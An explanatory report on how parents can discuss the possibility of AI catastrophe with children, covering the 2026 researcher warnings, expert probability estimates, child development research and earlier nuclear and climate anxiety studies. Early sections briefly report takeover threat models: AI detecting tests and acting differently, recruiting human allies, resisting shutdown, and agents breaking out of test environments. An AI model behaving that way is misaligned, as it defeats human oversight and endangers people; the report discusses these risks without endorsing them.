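# How parents talk with children about the possibility of AI catastrophe

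## Why are parents facing this question now?

An AI catastrophe is an outcome in which artificial intelligence causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Some of the researchers who build AI think this could happen while today's schoolchildren are still young. Others, equally eminent, think the fear is misplaced. For years it was mostly specialists who argued about this, but in September 2026 the argument reached the general public within days. Parents who had never thought about it had to decide what to tell a child who had heard that AI might kill everyone, and whether to say anything to a child who hadn't.

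The worry about AI catastrophe is separate from the worries that AI will take jobs and that chatbots will harm the children who use them, though people often mix them up. Most of what professionals have written for parents about AI concerns chatbots.

### Why some experts fear it and others do not

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* sorts the feared routes to catastrophe into two groups. People could use a very capable AI as a weapon, for instance to design a disease, or they could build a system they cannot control.

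The fear of losing control takes more explaining, because it doesn't depend on anyone intending harm. AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and AI already speeds up the research that produces the next AI. If each generation improves its successor faster than people can follow, the makers could end up with a system whose aims they do not understand. Researchers have not solved "alignment", the problem of making a system's aims match what people want, for systems of that kind. Testing may not expose the problem. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, argues that AI systems can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. He also does not expect that a government could simply switch such a system off. *Expert warns AI could create confusion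 to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a lecture in which he said the system could recruit human allies and set rival groups against each other until a person on the street could not tell whether AI, a company or the government was causing the trouble.

The fear is about future AI systems, not the chatbot on a family's phone. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that AI systems at the time could not cause a loss of control. AI would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown.

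The best-known dissenter is Yann LeCun. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, often described as computing's Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the possibility of AI wiping out humanity does not worry him "at all". When Forlini asked about OpenAI's AI agents hacking into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July 2026, LeCun blamed the engineers. He said the agents did what people had asked of them, inside test environments that leaked because their designers understood too little about security, and that all of it was preventable.

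That is a fair account of one incident, but it settles less than LeCun suggests. Christiano agrees with him that security at the leading companies is poor, and finds this alarming. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) summarises an interview in which Christiano said that repairs could take six to twelve months. He said developers should stop improving their training algorithms in the meantime, because a rival could steal the results and race ahead. The two men therefore disagree partly about whether companies will fix their mistakes before the systems become much more capable, and being a good computer scientist does not obviously help anyone predict that.

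Other sceptics doubt the motives or the track record of the people who give the warnings. Critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of talking up how powerful their products are in order to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would shut out competitors. The writer Cal Newport recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was months away. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025), written by a panel of five experts, found no consensus in the field, and there is still none.

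### How the claim reached families

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and explained why on X. He had worked in AI research for about three years, first at OpenAI and then for roughly four months at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". In his account, AI developers sincerely think their work could end in everyone's death before the decade is out, and executives who speak soberly to the press admit in private that they are afraid.

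Colleagues then publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes all three.

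Hubinger's reply probably did more than the resignation to make the claim hard to dismiss. Disillusioned employees had left AI companies before, but Hubinger was in charge of solving the problem at one of them and said, while still in the job, that it remained unsolved. The accusation that such warnings are marketing does not fit Coxon well, since he left two months before his shares in the company would have vested. It is harder to rule out for those who stayed, with Anthropic weeks away from selling shares to the public. But even LeCun, who has no sympathy for the warnings, calls them the worst marketing campaign imaginable.

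*The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg figure showing that Coxon's post had passed 150 million views by 10 September. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Jan Leike's very similar resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 about one million. The argument had hardly changed, but Lichtenberg says the public mood had. By the summer of 2026 most Americans opposed new data centres near their homes, and many were already angry with the industry over electricity prices. He also points to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible simply because people keep meeting it. For example, a parent who heard about extinction from five people that week may have heard about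 the same post each time. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against the warning.

The warning still spread quickly. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", while a Pentagon official dismissed the affair as a doom loop. The warning also reached parents. In *Parents confront a new fear*, Shammas (2026) reported for CNN that one mother read the posts on her way home from dropping her children at school.

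The warnings continued after September. When Christiano backed Coxon and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) noted that he had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and to turn out safe. On 9 November he opened a series of public lectures in Toronto by saying that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems with goals of their own would run the world's affairs, and that a person who wanted to stop them would have about as much chance as a private citizen against the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, and said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, according to the long quotations in Wells (2026), in *Driverless*. In a podcast interview a week later, speaking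 for himself and not for the board, he put the risk of a takeover over the following year nearer to 10% than to 1%.

### What the percentages mean

When these warnings reached families, most included someone's own estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe, which people in the field often call p(doom). The estimates in the press range from almost zero to near certainty.

| Who | Stated probability | Of what, and by when | Source |
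|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom", no period given | Axios, September 2026 |
| Paul Christiano | "something like a coin flip" | AI takeover within three years, if development continues as fast as possible | Wells, November 2026 |
| Paul Christiano | nearer 10% than 1% | AI takeover within a year | Constantin, November 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Interview with Axios, 2025 |
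| Elon Musk | about 20% | "Doom", no period given | Axios, September 2026 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction within three decades | Snoswell and colleagues, October 2025 |
| Evan Hubinger | more than 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade | Axios, September 2026 |
| Yann LeCun | no figure | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Axios, September 2026 |

These figures measure different things. Some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control that most people survive. The estimates also cover different periods and depend on different conditions. Christiano gives even odds on the assumption that nobody slows down, but he hopes that governments will step in and lower the risk.

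These estimates also don't rest on calculations that an outsider could check. Hinton, whose estimate newspapers quote more than any other, told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". In Fortune's *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, he says he thinks nearly all experts could agree that the chance of a takeover is above 1% and below 99%. A guess from someone who knows the technology well is still worth something, and it is hard to see how anyone could make a firmer estimate of a danger without precedent. But readers can learn almost nothing from the difference between one person's estimate of 10% and another's of 20%.

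Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* explains that inside a laboratory, a 10% chance of catastrophe can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. People outside compare the figure with the risks they accept from a plane or a medicine, and nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. A twelve-year-old who hears the number in a video will most likely interpret it as the public does.

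### What official guidance leaves out

Parents who looked for professional advice that autumn would have found plenty about AI but almost nothing about the possibility of catastrophe. *Is AI Dangerous for Children?* (2025) is a fact sheet for families from the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry. The dangers it lists are overreliance on chatbots, loss of privacy, faked images, cheating at school and unproven mental-health apps. National Public Radio's guide, which Michigan Public ran as *How to talk to your teen about AI*, covers homework, chatbots and household rules. UNICEF suggests that parents explain AI to young children through familiar things such as a robot vacuum cleaner, which follows instructions and does not think or feel as people do. This is a sensible way to explain a device, but it gives parents little to go on when a child asks whether future AI will kill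 everyone.

The AACAP and NPR guides date from 2025, so it is no surprise that they don't cover fears of AI catastrophe. Later guides don't cover them either. The American Psychological Association's guide of June 2026 is about using chatbots safely for mental health, judging by the summary in epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026). PBS News' *Helpful or harmful?* (2026) came out four weeks after Coxon's post but is about young children's use of AI and AI toys. Searches up to early December 2026 found no advice from any professional body on children's fears of AI catastrophe. Some may exist in a newsletter or behind a membership page, but a worried parent would not easily find it.

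Sometimes the omission is deliberate. In a column for ParentMap, a magazine for families in the Seattle area, a psychologist mentions Hinton's and Bengio's warnings, admits that they are enough to leave a parent slightly terrified, and then sets "doomsday scenarios" aside to discuss what teenagers do with chatbots in their bedrooms. That choice is defensible, since teenagers already use chatbots and a psychologist can say something useful about them, but it leaves the question of catastrophe to newspaper opinion pages. Bernard and McNall (2026), in *Let's have open and intelligent conversations with our children about AI*, open with Stephen Hawking's warning about the end of the human race and urge parents and schools to put children at ease with the technology. Karnal and Kreiter (2026), in *What We Tell Our Kids About AI*, want more attention for what is going right. Both pieces are less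 useful to parents who don't already believe that things will turn out well.

### Who does give advice

Two groups can help such a parent. The first is clinicians who treat anxious children and their families. They were already encountering the subject before September. The American Psychiatric Association's *Annual Mental Health Poll Finds Americans Anxious About Current Events* (2026) showed that concern about emerging technology had risen over the previous year, and by October more people were bringing their fears about AI to therapists, according to Coleman's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (2026). In ParentMap's *'My Daughter Is Scared of the Future. So Am I.'* (2026), published twelve days before Coxon resigned, a clinician answers nearly the same question. A parent asks how to help a 12-year-old who worries about climate change and AI, when the parent worries too and does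 not want to pretend that all is well.

The columnist's reply shows what clinicians know about how anxiety sustains itself, how a loving conversation can make it worse, and how a parent can take a fear seriously without joining in. It also shows gaps in that knowledge. She accepts that the forecasts about AI are frightening but does not examine them, and her example of an AI worry is about jobs. Her evidence comes from other subjects, chiefly family anxiety and young people's fears of nuclear war and climate change. How well it applies to fears about AI is an open question, particularly for a parent who thinks the danger is a few years away.

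The second group is parents in the AI safety community, the loose network of researchers, campaigners and forum writers who work on preventing AI catastrophe or take it seriously. They know the arguments and can tell a child what the experts disagree about. Many have lived with the fear for years, and some have had to answer a child who overheard talk of it at home. But they write without clinical training, mostly about their own few children, and parents whose child took the news badly may be less willing to write about it. Their households are also unusual because some of these parents can tell their child that they are working on the problem. Neither group can show that its approach works, because no study appears to have tested any way of talking to children about AI catastrophe.

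## What can children understand about it at different ages?

To understand "AI might kill everyone", a child has to know what death is and that something frightening on a screen can be real. The child also has to understand that something that might happen also might not, and what a danger a few years away means today. Children develop these abilities at different ages, so a child can have one without the others.

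### What children already fear about AI

UK Safer Internet Centre's *Safer Internet Day 2026 Report* (2026) found that 97% of 8- to 17-year-olds had used AI. Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 and found that 86% had used it, but more than four in ten said no parent or guardian had ever talked with them about AI safety. Among those aged 9 to 12, 47% had never had that conversation, according to PBS News' *Why the tween years are a good time to talk* (2026). "AI safety" here means using AI safely, so even children who had discussed it with a parent or guardian may never have discussed catastrophe.

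When asked in surveys what worries them about AI, children mostly mention school, work and losing the ability to think for themselves. The most detailed answers come from *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in September and October 2025. About a quarter (26%) expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years. Asked why, 34% of this group wrote about overreliance or the loss of critical thinking and creativity, and a quarter wrote about jobs. About one in ten of the group called AI a threat or ripe for misuse, including a girl who wrote that "the wrong person could make AI turn against humans". They were roughly one in forty of all the teenagers surveyed, and some of them presumably meant ordinary misuse rather than catastrophe.

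Other surveys give a similar picture:

- Compare the Cloud's *AI Anxiety Among Teens as 36% Worry It Will Take Their Jobs* reports a 2026 BBC survey of 4,500 people aged 13 to 16. The 36% worried that AI would eliminate the career they were planning.
- The 74's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026) reports a Gallup survey of people aged 14 to 29, many of them adults. AI made 31% angry, up nine points in a year, and they cited its effects on their minds and careers.
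- In a 2024 poll of American teenagers covered by TIME, immediate threats topped the list of concerns, led by AI-generated misinformation at 59%.
- *If anybody finds out you are in BIG TROUBLE* (2025), a pilot study of 37 American children aged 9 and 10, found fears of relying on AI too much, getting punished for using it and failing later on.

Children who fear catastrophe may not have mentioned it in these surveys, because people answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first. A teenager who writes about jobs might still say yes if asked directly about extinction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found in September 2026 that 61% of liberal and 44% of conservative American adults were concerned about it. There appears to be no comparable survey of children, and the surveys above all came before Jacob Coxon's resignation that month.

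The closest figure for teenagers comes from TeenVoice's *You’ll Be Surprised by These Facts About AI and Teens* (2024), which says a third of them think AI will become self-aware and target humans. The evidence is weak, because the firm sells research to marketers and gives neither its sample size nor the wording of its question. Still, the idea was familiar to children well before 2026. The World Economic Forum's *Children’s ethical standards can help us build human-centric AI* (2023) includes the demand "Robots should not take over the world", and EdCentral's *‘It might take over the world’* reports the same fear from pupils who gave their views on government use of AI.

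Children may well hear about the newer warnings at home. In a YouGov survey of 708 American children aged 8 to 14, 62% said they got their news from family, more than from any other source (Coleman, *Gen Alpha kids are concerned for the future*).

### What children know about death

Psychologists divide the idea of death into parts: it is final, it comes to every living thing, the body and mind stop working, and it has physical causes. *Children's understanding of death* (Speece and Brent, 1984) reviewed the research on the first three and concluded that most healthy children in modern urban societies understand them between the ages of five and seven. Children usually understand the causes later.

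For *Children's and adults' understanding of death*, Panagiotaki, Hopkins and colleagues interviewed 93 British children aged 4 to 11. They asked, for example, whether a dead person can come back to life, and whether the dead need food or have dreams. The table gives the share of children whose answers were purely biological.

| What the child has to understand | Ages 4–5 | Ages 6–9 | Ages 10–11 |
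|---|---|---|---|
| All people die | 53% | 81% | 100% |
| All living things die | 42% | 64% | 86% |
| Death is final | 68% | 74% | 47% |
| Body and mind stop working | 68% | 60% | 38% |
| Death has bodily causes | 5% | 30% | 52% |

The figures for causes are low because the researchers required children to explain what goes wrong inside the body. A child who said only that people die from illness or accidents did not meet that standard. So most five-year-olds can understand that something might kill people, even if they cannot explain how.

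By ages 10 and 11, many children combine biology with religious or spiritual ideas, such as a soul that moves to another body, so the fall at those ages does not mean that they forget what death is. Some children of every age in the study were also confused about the mind. Of the 31 who gave mistaken, non-religious answers about what stops at death, 29 thought that a dead person can dream.

These interviews were about ordinary death, where one person dies and others remain. Extinction is harder to understand because a child has to imagine everyone dying at around the same time. A young child will probably think first of their parents dying and of being left alone, although extinction would leave nobody behind.

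### Why "might" is a hard word

Children between about three and eight tend to reject unfamiliar facts, and *The Role of Book Features in Young Children's Transfer of Information* cites researchers who call them "naïve skeptics". Some five-year-olds also believe that nobody on television is real, while seven-year-olds are somewhat better at telling the news from a cartoon, according to research reviewed in *Children’s Reality Status Judgments of Digital Media*.

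In *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality*, Pabla, Shtulman and Friedman (2025) tested this scepticism on 159 Canadian children aged four to seven. They asked some children whether unusual things could happen in real life, such as someone having a pet peacock or eating pickle-flavoured ice cream, and asked the others whether anyone had ever done them. Both groups mostly said no. In earlier experiments, four-year-olds rejected improbable events nearly as often as impossible ones, and six-year-olds rejected about half of the improbable ones. Even eight-year-olds accepted fewer improbable events than adults. Young children also sometimes say that people can't do things that are wrong, so a six-year-old might reason that nobody could build a dangerous AI because it would be wrong to do so.

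Other experiments seem to suggest the opposite. In *Minimal representations of possibility at age 3* (Leahy, Huemer and colleagues, 2022), researchers hid one coin in a single chest and another in one of a pair of chests. A child who wants a coin should choose the single chest, which certainly holds one. Three-year-olds did so only about 60% of the time. When another group was allowed to throw a chest away first, the children usually, and sensibly, discarded one of the pair. But they then chose between the two remaining chests as if both were sure to hold a coin. They seemed to have guessed where the second coin was and treated the guess as fact.

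Children say "maybe" by age two or three, but Leahy and colleagues cite a study in which most four-year-olds thought that merely possible events had to happen. *Thinking about possibilities*, however, describes an experiment in which even 14-month-olds seemed to keep two alternatives in mind. It is still unclear whether young children lack the idea of a mere possibility or have it and struggle to use it. Either way, a four-year-old may hear a parent's "might" as "will".

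Young children reject unlikely events yet treat possible ones as certain. One possible explanation for both results is that they judge an event by whether they can picture it happening, so they think it is impossible if they can't and certain if they can. Pabla and colleagues note that children accept more improbable events after hearing about a similar event or, in some cases, about how the event could happen. If the explanation is right, a careful account of how AI could kill people might lead a five-year-old who thought this couldn't happen to think it will, rather than that it probably won't. Nobody appears to have tested this with AI.

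Older children understand "might" better, but still find the numbers and dates in the news difficult. Schools commonly introduce percentages between the ages of nine and twelve, so a 10% chance means little to most younger children. Some of the warnings in September 2026 referred to the end of the decade, which seems soon to a parent but distant to an eight-year-old, for whom four years is half a lifetime.

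The psychologist Jean Piaget thought that children begin to reason systematically about hypothetical situations at around 11 or 12. Later psychologists have found that the change is more gradual and varies with the child and the subject. A child who can reason this way can accept an assumption for the sake of argument and work out what follows. They can understand that Paul Christiano's "coin flip" applies only if nobody slows AI development down. A nine-year-old is more likely to hear only that an expert thinks there is a one-in-two chance.

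### Why older children may be more frightened

Children can become more frightened of abstract threats as they understand more. Joanne Cantor, a communication researcher at the University of Wisconsin, had studied the emotional effects of media on some 1,200 children when Education Week (1996) profiled her work. In *Fear and the Media*, she describes how fears change with age. Preschoolers fear things that look frightening, older primary-school children respond more to what a character does or could do, and teenagers are more disturbed by abstract dangers.

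In one experiment, Cantor's team showed children an episode of *The Incredible Hulk*. Preschoolers were most afraid when the hero turned into a green monster. Older children were least afraid at that moment, because they knew the Hulk was good and was coming to the rescue. Preschoolers are also less likely than older children to fear something that looks attractive but is harmful. So a friendly voice on a parent's phone is unlikely to scare a four-year-old, whatever the parent says about AI, but a picture of a robot with red eyes may frighten the child at once.

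The closest parallel to AI catastrophe in this research is *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. For *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film*, Cantor, Wilson and Hoffner (1986) telephoned parents of children aged 3 to 18 the night after it aired. Parents reported that older children were more upset, although the film was not very upsetting overall. Cantor also describes a survey on Gulf War coverage, in which younger children were more likely to fear what they could see, such as exploding missiles, and teenagers were more disturbed by the possibility that the war would spread. AI catastrophe has no footage, and most of the fear comes from following an argument, so this evidence suggests that a 14-year-old is more likely to be frightened by it than a five-year-old.

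That prediction has limits, partly because the 1986 survey relied on parents' reports, and Cantor notes that parents tend to underestimate how often children are frightened. Teenagers may simply have been better at telling their parents how they felt. Younger children are also more vulnerable to frightening media in general. Pearce and Field (2016), in *The impact of "scary" TV and film on children's internalizing emotions*, pooled the available studies and found larger effects in children under 10. The average effect was fairly small (a correlation of 0.18), but individual children in some studies reacted dramatically.

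Studies conflict on whether a threat affects children more when it is real. In *Children's Direct Fright and Worry Reactions to Violence*, children reported more fear when researchers described threats such as murder and war as news rather than fiction. Pearce and Field found no significant difference between factual and fictional material across their studies. Many children first met killer AI in a story, and neither study settles whether it becomes more frightening when a parent confirms that scientists take it seriously.

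Age also affects whether an explanation helps. In *Modifying fear responses to mass media in preschool and elementary school children* (1984), Cantor and Wilson gave children instructions before a frightening film scene. The instructions changed the reactions of 9- to 11-year-olds but not those of 3- to 5-year-olds. Cantor warns that telling younger children a real danger is unlikely can make them more afraid, because they sometimes misunderstand the explanation. This matters for AI because "it probably won't happen" is the most reassuring thing many worried parents can honestly say.

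### What a child is likely to hear

A child's age is only a rough guide. Panagiotaki and colleagues interviewed four- and five-year-olds about death, and 47% gave mostly biological answers while 42% mostly did not. Two children in the same reception class could therefore understand "kill everyone" very differently. Parents' religion and education explained some of the variation, but intelligence and the death of a relative explained little. Talking about death at home doesn't reliably help children understand it sooner. Liu and Liu (2024), in *Research on the development of the concept of death in children*, studied 114 Chinese children aged five and six. Those whose families talked openly about death knew more about its causes but were less likely to understand that everyone dies.

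A child's temperament and what their friends say also matter, and a parent usually has to ask what the child has heard before deciding how to answer. The table below applies the research to one sentence, "AI might kill everyone." Its entries are educated guesses, since no study has asked children what they think that sentence means, and the guesses for the oldest group have the least research behind them.

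| Age | What the child is likely to take from "AI might kill everyone" | Likely misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 | Something bad could hurt me or my parents. Some children will decide that it is pretend and forget about it. | "Might" means "will", or the whole thing is impossible. The danger is a monster or robot that could come to the house. |
| 7 to 11 | People would really die and not come back. The child may picture robots from a film and ask when they are coming. | The chatbot at school or on the family's phone is already dangerous. "Unlikely" offers little comfort, especially to the younger ones. |
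| 12 to 14 | This is a real possibility that serious people believe in, and it could happen before I grow up. | A figure such as 10% is a calculated risk, like the odds in a maths problem. If experts are afraid, they must all agree. |
| 15 to 18 | There is an argument here that I can follow and check, and it affects my plans for study and work. | Understanding the argument means knowing how it will end. Catastrophe is either certain or just marketing. |

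## What did research on nuclear war and climate change find?

Earlier generations of children also grew up hearing that everyone might die. Psychologists asked children about nuclear war in the early 1960s and much more often in the 1980s, and in recent years they have asked about climate change. These studies are the closest evidence on how warnings about AI might affect children. Most measure how many children were frightened, and far fewer examine what their parents had said.

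### How many children expected a nuclear war

After the Berlin crisis of 1961, two American psychologists, Sibylle Escalona and Milton Schwebel, separately surveyed young people aged 10 to 18. Both found that many feared and expected nuclear war, according to an opinion piece in The Harvard Crimson (1984).

*Children's responses to the nuclear war threat* (Escalona, 1964) describes pilot studies in which Escalona's group tried not to suggest the idea of nuclear war to children. They asked 311 children in and around New York what the world might be like in ten years and what they would wish for. The children wrote about trips to the moon, robots and money, but 70% of them also brought up war or peace. One answered, "We be dead." Escalona warned that the samples were too limited to support general conclusions, even about New York.

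Interest revived in the late 1970s. *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War* (Beardslee, 1986) reviews the studies that followed, starting with one by Beardslee and his fellow psychiatrist John Mack. They gave questionnaires to 1,143 high-school students in three American cities between 1978 and 1980. Most of the students surveyed in 1980 thought a nuclear war was possible, and a substantial minority thought it likely. Beardslee acknowledges that he and Mack had not sampled schools systematically, and that the students knew what the researchers were interested in because the questions were only about nuclear matters.

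Monitoring the Future, an annual survey of American students in their last year of high school, avoided both problems. It drew on about 130 schools and more than 16,000 students a year, and nuclear war was one topic among many. Between 1976 and 1982, the share of boys who often worried about nuclear war rose from 7% to 31%. The share of students who agreed that nuclear or biological annihilation would probably be everyone's fate within their lifetime rose from 23% to 35% among boys and from 20% to 36% among girls. Yet most students in 1982 also agreed that the human race had come through tough times before and would do so again.

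Other surveys in Beardslee's review produced very different figures, partly because the researchers asked different questions.

| Who answered | What the researchers asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 514 Americans aged 13–18 (Gallup, 1984) | How likely is a nuclear war in your lifetime? | 51% somewhat likely, 15% very likely |
| 356 Chicago high-school students (Offer and colleagues, 1983–84) | What problems face the world? | About a fifth mentioned nuclear war or nuclear energy |
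| 913 Californians aged 11–19 (Goldenring and Doctor, 1983) | How much do you worry about each of these 20 things? | Nuclear war came third, after a parent's death and bad grades |
| 6,851 Finns aged 12–18 (Solantaus and colleagues) | What are your three main fears? | 81% named war |

A teenager who tells Gallup that war is likely may rarely think about it otherwise. The same caution applies to any poll that asks teenagers directly about AI and extinction.

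### Was it only the children of activists?

Robert Coles, a Harvard psychiatrist, thought his colleagues had been too quick to believe what children wrote on questionnaires. He interviewed about 100 children 25 to 30 times each, and another 200 about five times each. According to Beardslee, Coles concluded that the children who were deeply worried about nuclear war came largely or entirely from upper-class families involved in the antinuclear movement. The Black children he knew in Roxbury, a Boston neighbourhood, talked about drugs, drink and a future without work. Coles complained that reporters and some social scientists interviewed children the morning after a television drama about nuclear war and took their fear at face value.

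Beardslee replied that Coles had not explained how he chose the children or whose interviews he reported. The big surveys also contradict the claim about class. In Monitoring the Future, students who did not plan to go to college were more pessimistic than those who did, and 46% of Black students expected annihilation in their lifetime, compared with 34% of white students. *Adolescents and nuclear arms issues*, a survey of 10,720 high-school students in New Jersey, found that a fifth expected to die in a nuclear blast and that answers were similar across economic backgrounds.

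Coles and his critics may both have been right, because they measured different things. Class seems to have affected how much children dwelt on nuclear war more than whether they expected it. In Escalona's study, 39% of the poorest children brought up war without prompting, excluding a small and very pessimistic group from Harlem, compared with 62% of lower-middle-class children and 100% of upper-middle-class children. But the poorer children who did mention war were at least as pessimistic about it as the others. Escalona thought that poorer children worried less about remote dangers because they were preoccupied with money, school and gangs.

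Something similar may happen with AI. The children who think about catastrophe most are probably those whose parents talk about it most. Other children would probably tell a pollster they worry about AI, but spend more time worrying about everyday things like exams.

Coles also hinted that his colleagues' politics had influenced their research, and the Crimson's writer made the accusation openly. Many of these researchers did want disarmament. Escalona compared studying children's fears to reassuring the children in a burning house instead of putting out the fire. Her politics are a reason to read the questions behind her figures closely, though they don't make the figures wrong. The same caution applies to surveys about AI, whether they come from campaigners against it or from companies selling it to schools.

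### Did the fear do lasting harm?

By 1986 no study had shown that the threat of nuclear war caused serious mental illness in children, and Beardslee noted that no large study had tried to find out whether it did.

Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman then looked more closely at American students' answers to the Monitoring the Future survey from 1975 to 1984. They found that "nuclear anxiety" combined two attitudes, which they called concern and despair. Concern mainly meant worrying often about nuclear war, according to Powell's University of Chicago master's thesis. *Nuclear Despair and Nuclear Concern among U.S. High School Seniors* reports that the two attitudes were barely correlated. Concerned students were more interested in government and more inclined to think they could influence it. Despairing students tended to have low self-esteem, feel politically alienated and show signs of poor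 mental health.

A survey of more than 1,000 students in Toronto had similar results. Students who felt afraid of nuclear war almost every day thought more about their own future than others did and were more likely to believe they could influence politics. Those who said they had no fear at all expressed the most helplessness and the least interest in planning their lives. This suggests that a teenager who often talks about AI catastrophe may be coping well, while one who says that nothing matters may need more attention. The surveys can't show that despair about nuclear war damaged anyone's mental health, though, because a depressed teenager may despair about most things, including nuclear war.

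*Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders* (Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues, 2004) followed young people over time. In the weeks before the Gulf War of January 1991, 1,518 Finnish high-school students received a questionnaire, and just under half agreed to take part in a follow-up. In 1995 the researchers gave them a standard screening test for problems such as anxiety and depression, and analysed the results of 626 people who had not used mental health services by the end of 1991. Among those who had never feared nuclear war in the four weeks before the first questionnaire, 24% scored high enough to suggest a disorder, compared with 32% of those who had feared it less than once a week and 42% of those who had feared it at least weekly.

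Students with weekly fear still had roughly twice the odds of a high score after the researchers adjusted for general anxiety and how students dealt with distress. General anxiety was a stronger predictor, with odds about four and a half times as high in the most anxious group as in the least anxious. Although their title uses the word "increases", Poikolainen and colleagues conclude that the fear could have contributed to later problems or could have been only a sign that a teenager was vulnerable.

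These results don't fit well with the American ones, because frequent fear sounds more like concern than despair. Perhaps the question about "fear" measured a more intense feeling than the one about "worry", or perhaps the Finns answered differently because a war was about to begin. Nobody settled the question, because the research almost stopped when the Cold War ended. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Nuclear Risk Research Gap* (2026) describes a review that found almost nothing published between the late 1990s and the mid-2010s. It also describes more recent work, including a survey of nearly 600 Czech university students after Russia invaded Ukraine. About 40% felt depressed at the possibility of nuclear war, but the researchers surveyed them only once, so they could not separate cause from effect.

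### What did the parents have to do with it?

Children in the 1980s mostly learned about nuclear war from television, newspapers and school. Of the Californians Goldenring and Doctor surveyed, 51% had never talked to their parents about it and another 39% had done so only a few times. The Toronto students said their families discussed it less than unemployment or career plans. In a Swedish survey of 917 teenagers aged 13 to 15, 63% seldom or never talked to anyone about their worries, and 46% thought adults cared very little about the threat. Some of those adults may have been frightened and kept quiet to protect their children, and the children may have mistaken this for indifference.

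The most worried Californians had talked to their parents more than the others had. They also scored better on self-esteem and adjustment, and were more hopeful that people could prevent a war. These results don't establish that talking helped them, because a worried child may start more conversations, and a close family may produce both more talk and a more confident teenager. The researchers also asked only how often families talked, so a calm explanation would have counted the same as co-rumination, in which two people go over a fear repeatedly without resolving it.

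In 1983 researchers questioned 293 young people at two Soviet summer camps, and 75% thought people could prevent a nuclear war, compared with 25% of a comparable American group. Soviet families also seemed to discuss the subject more. But these differences are hard to interpret, because nearly all the Soviet children had taken part in official peace education and one of the camps was for children picked for their achievements.

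Escalona theorized that children were harmed less by knowing about the bomb than by seeing that adults could not cope with it. Some adults avoided the subject, and others despaired in front of their children. She thought children needed to see someone face the problem and act without being sure of success, but few adults showed them this. She did not test her theory, and only a few later researchers questioned parents and children from the same families.

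*Nuclear fear and children*, a Kent State University thesis about 10-year-olds, offers partial support for the idea that parents pass their fear on to their children. Children paid more attention to nuclear issues when their parents did, and they felt more hopeless about the arms race the more their parents worried about war. But they were also more afraid of dying in a war when their parents worried less about surviving one, which is hard to explain if parents simply pass on their fear. *Nuclear family* (Hamilton, Knox and Keilin, 1986) found almost no relationship between the nuclear attitudes and feelings of 317 college students and those of their parents. The students and parents were also poor at guessing what each other thought.

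The two studies' results may differ because parents matter more to a 10-year-old than to a college student, or because the studies measured different things. *Children's and Adolescents' Response to the Prospect of Nuclear War* (Boyd, Wallinga and colleagues, 1994) reviewed the field and found few studies of families and little research on young children. The Finnish researchers asked only whether each student had someone to talk to about personal problems, and the answer did not predict later mental health. They did not measure what parents said about war. None of this nuclear research shows that what parents said made children more or less afraid.

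### What climate research adds

In the best-known survey of climate anxiety, *Climate anxiety in children and young people* (2021), Hickman, Marks and colleagues questioned 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, including Nigeria, India, Brazil and the United States. It was much larger than most of the nuclear surveys. *Hope and Fear* (2026), a survey of older adolescents in northern California, cites the main results of the 2021 survey: 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, 75% found the future frightening, and 39% hesitated to have children because of climate change. The result closest to the fear of AI catastrophe, cited in *How children make sense of climate change* (2023), is that 56% believed that "humanity is doomed".

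Young people can mean many things by "doomed", and most who say it presumably still study and plan for the future. In the same survey, 45% said that their feelings about climate change interfered with daily life, as did 38% in a 2023 survey of young American adults. A single questionnaire can't show whether climate change made their lives harder or whether people who were already struggling became unhappy about it too.

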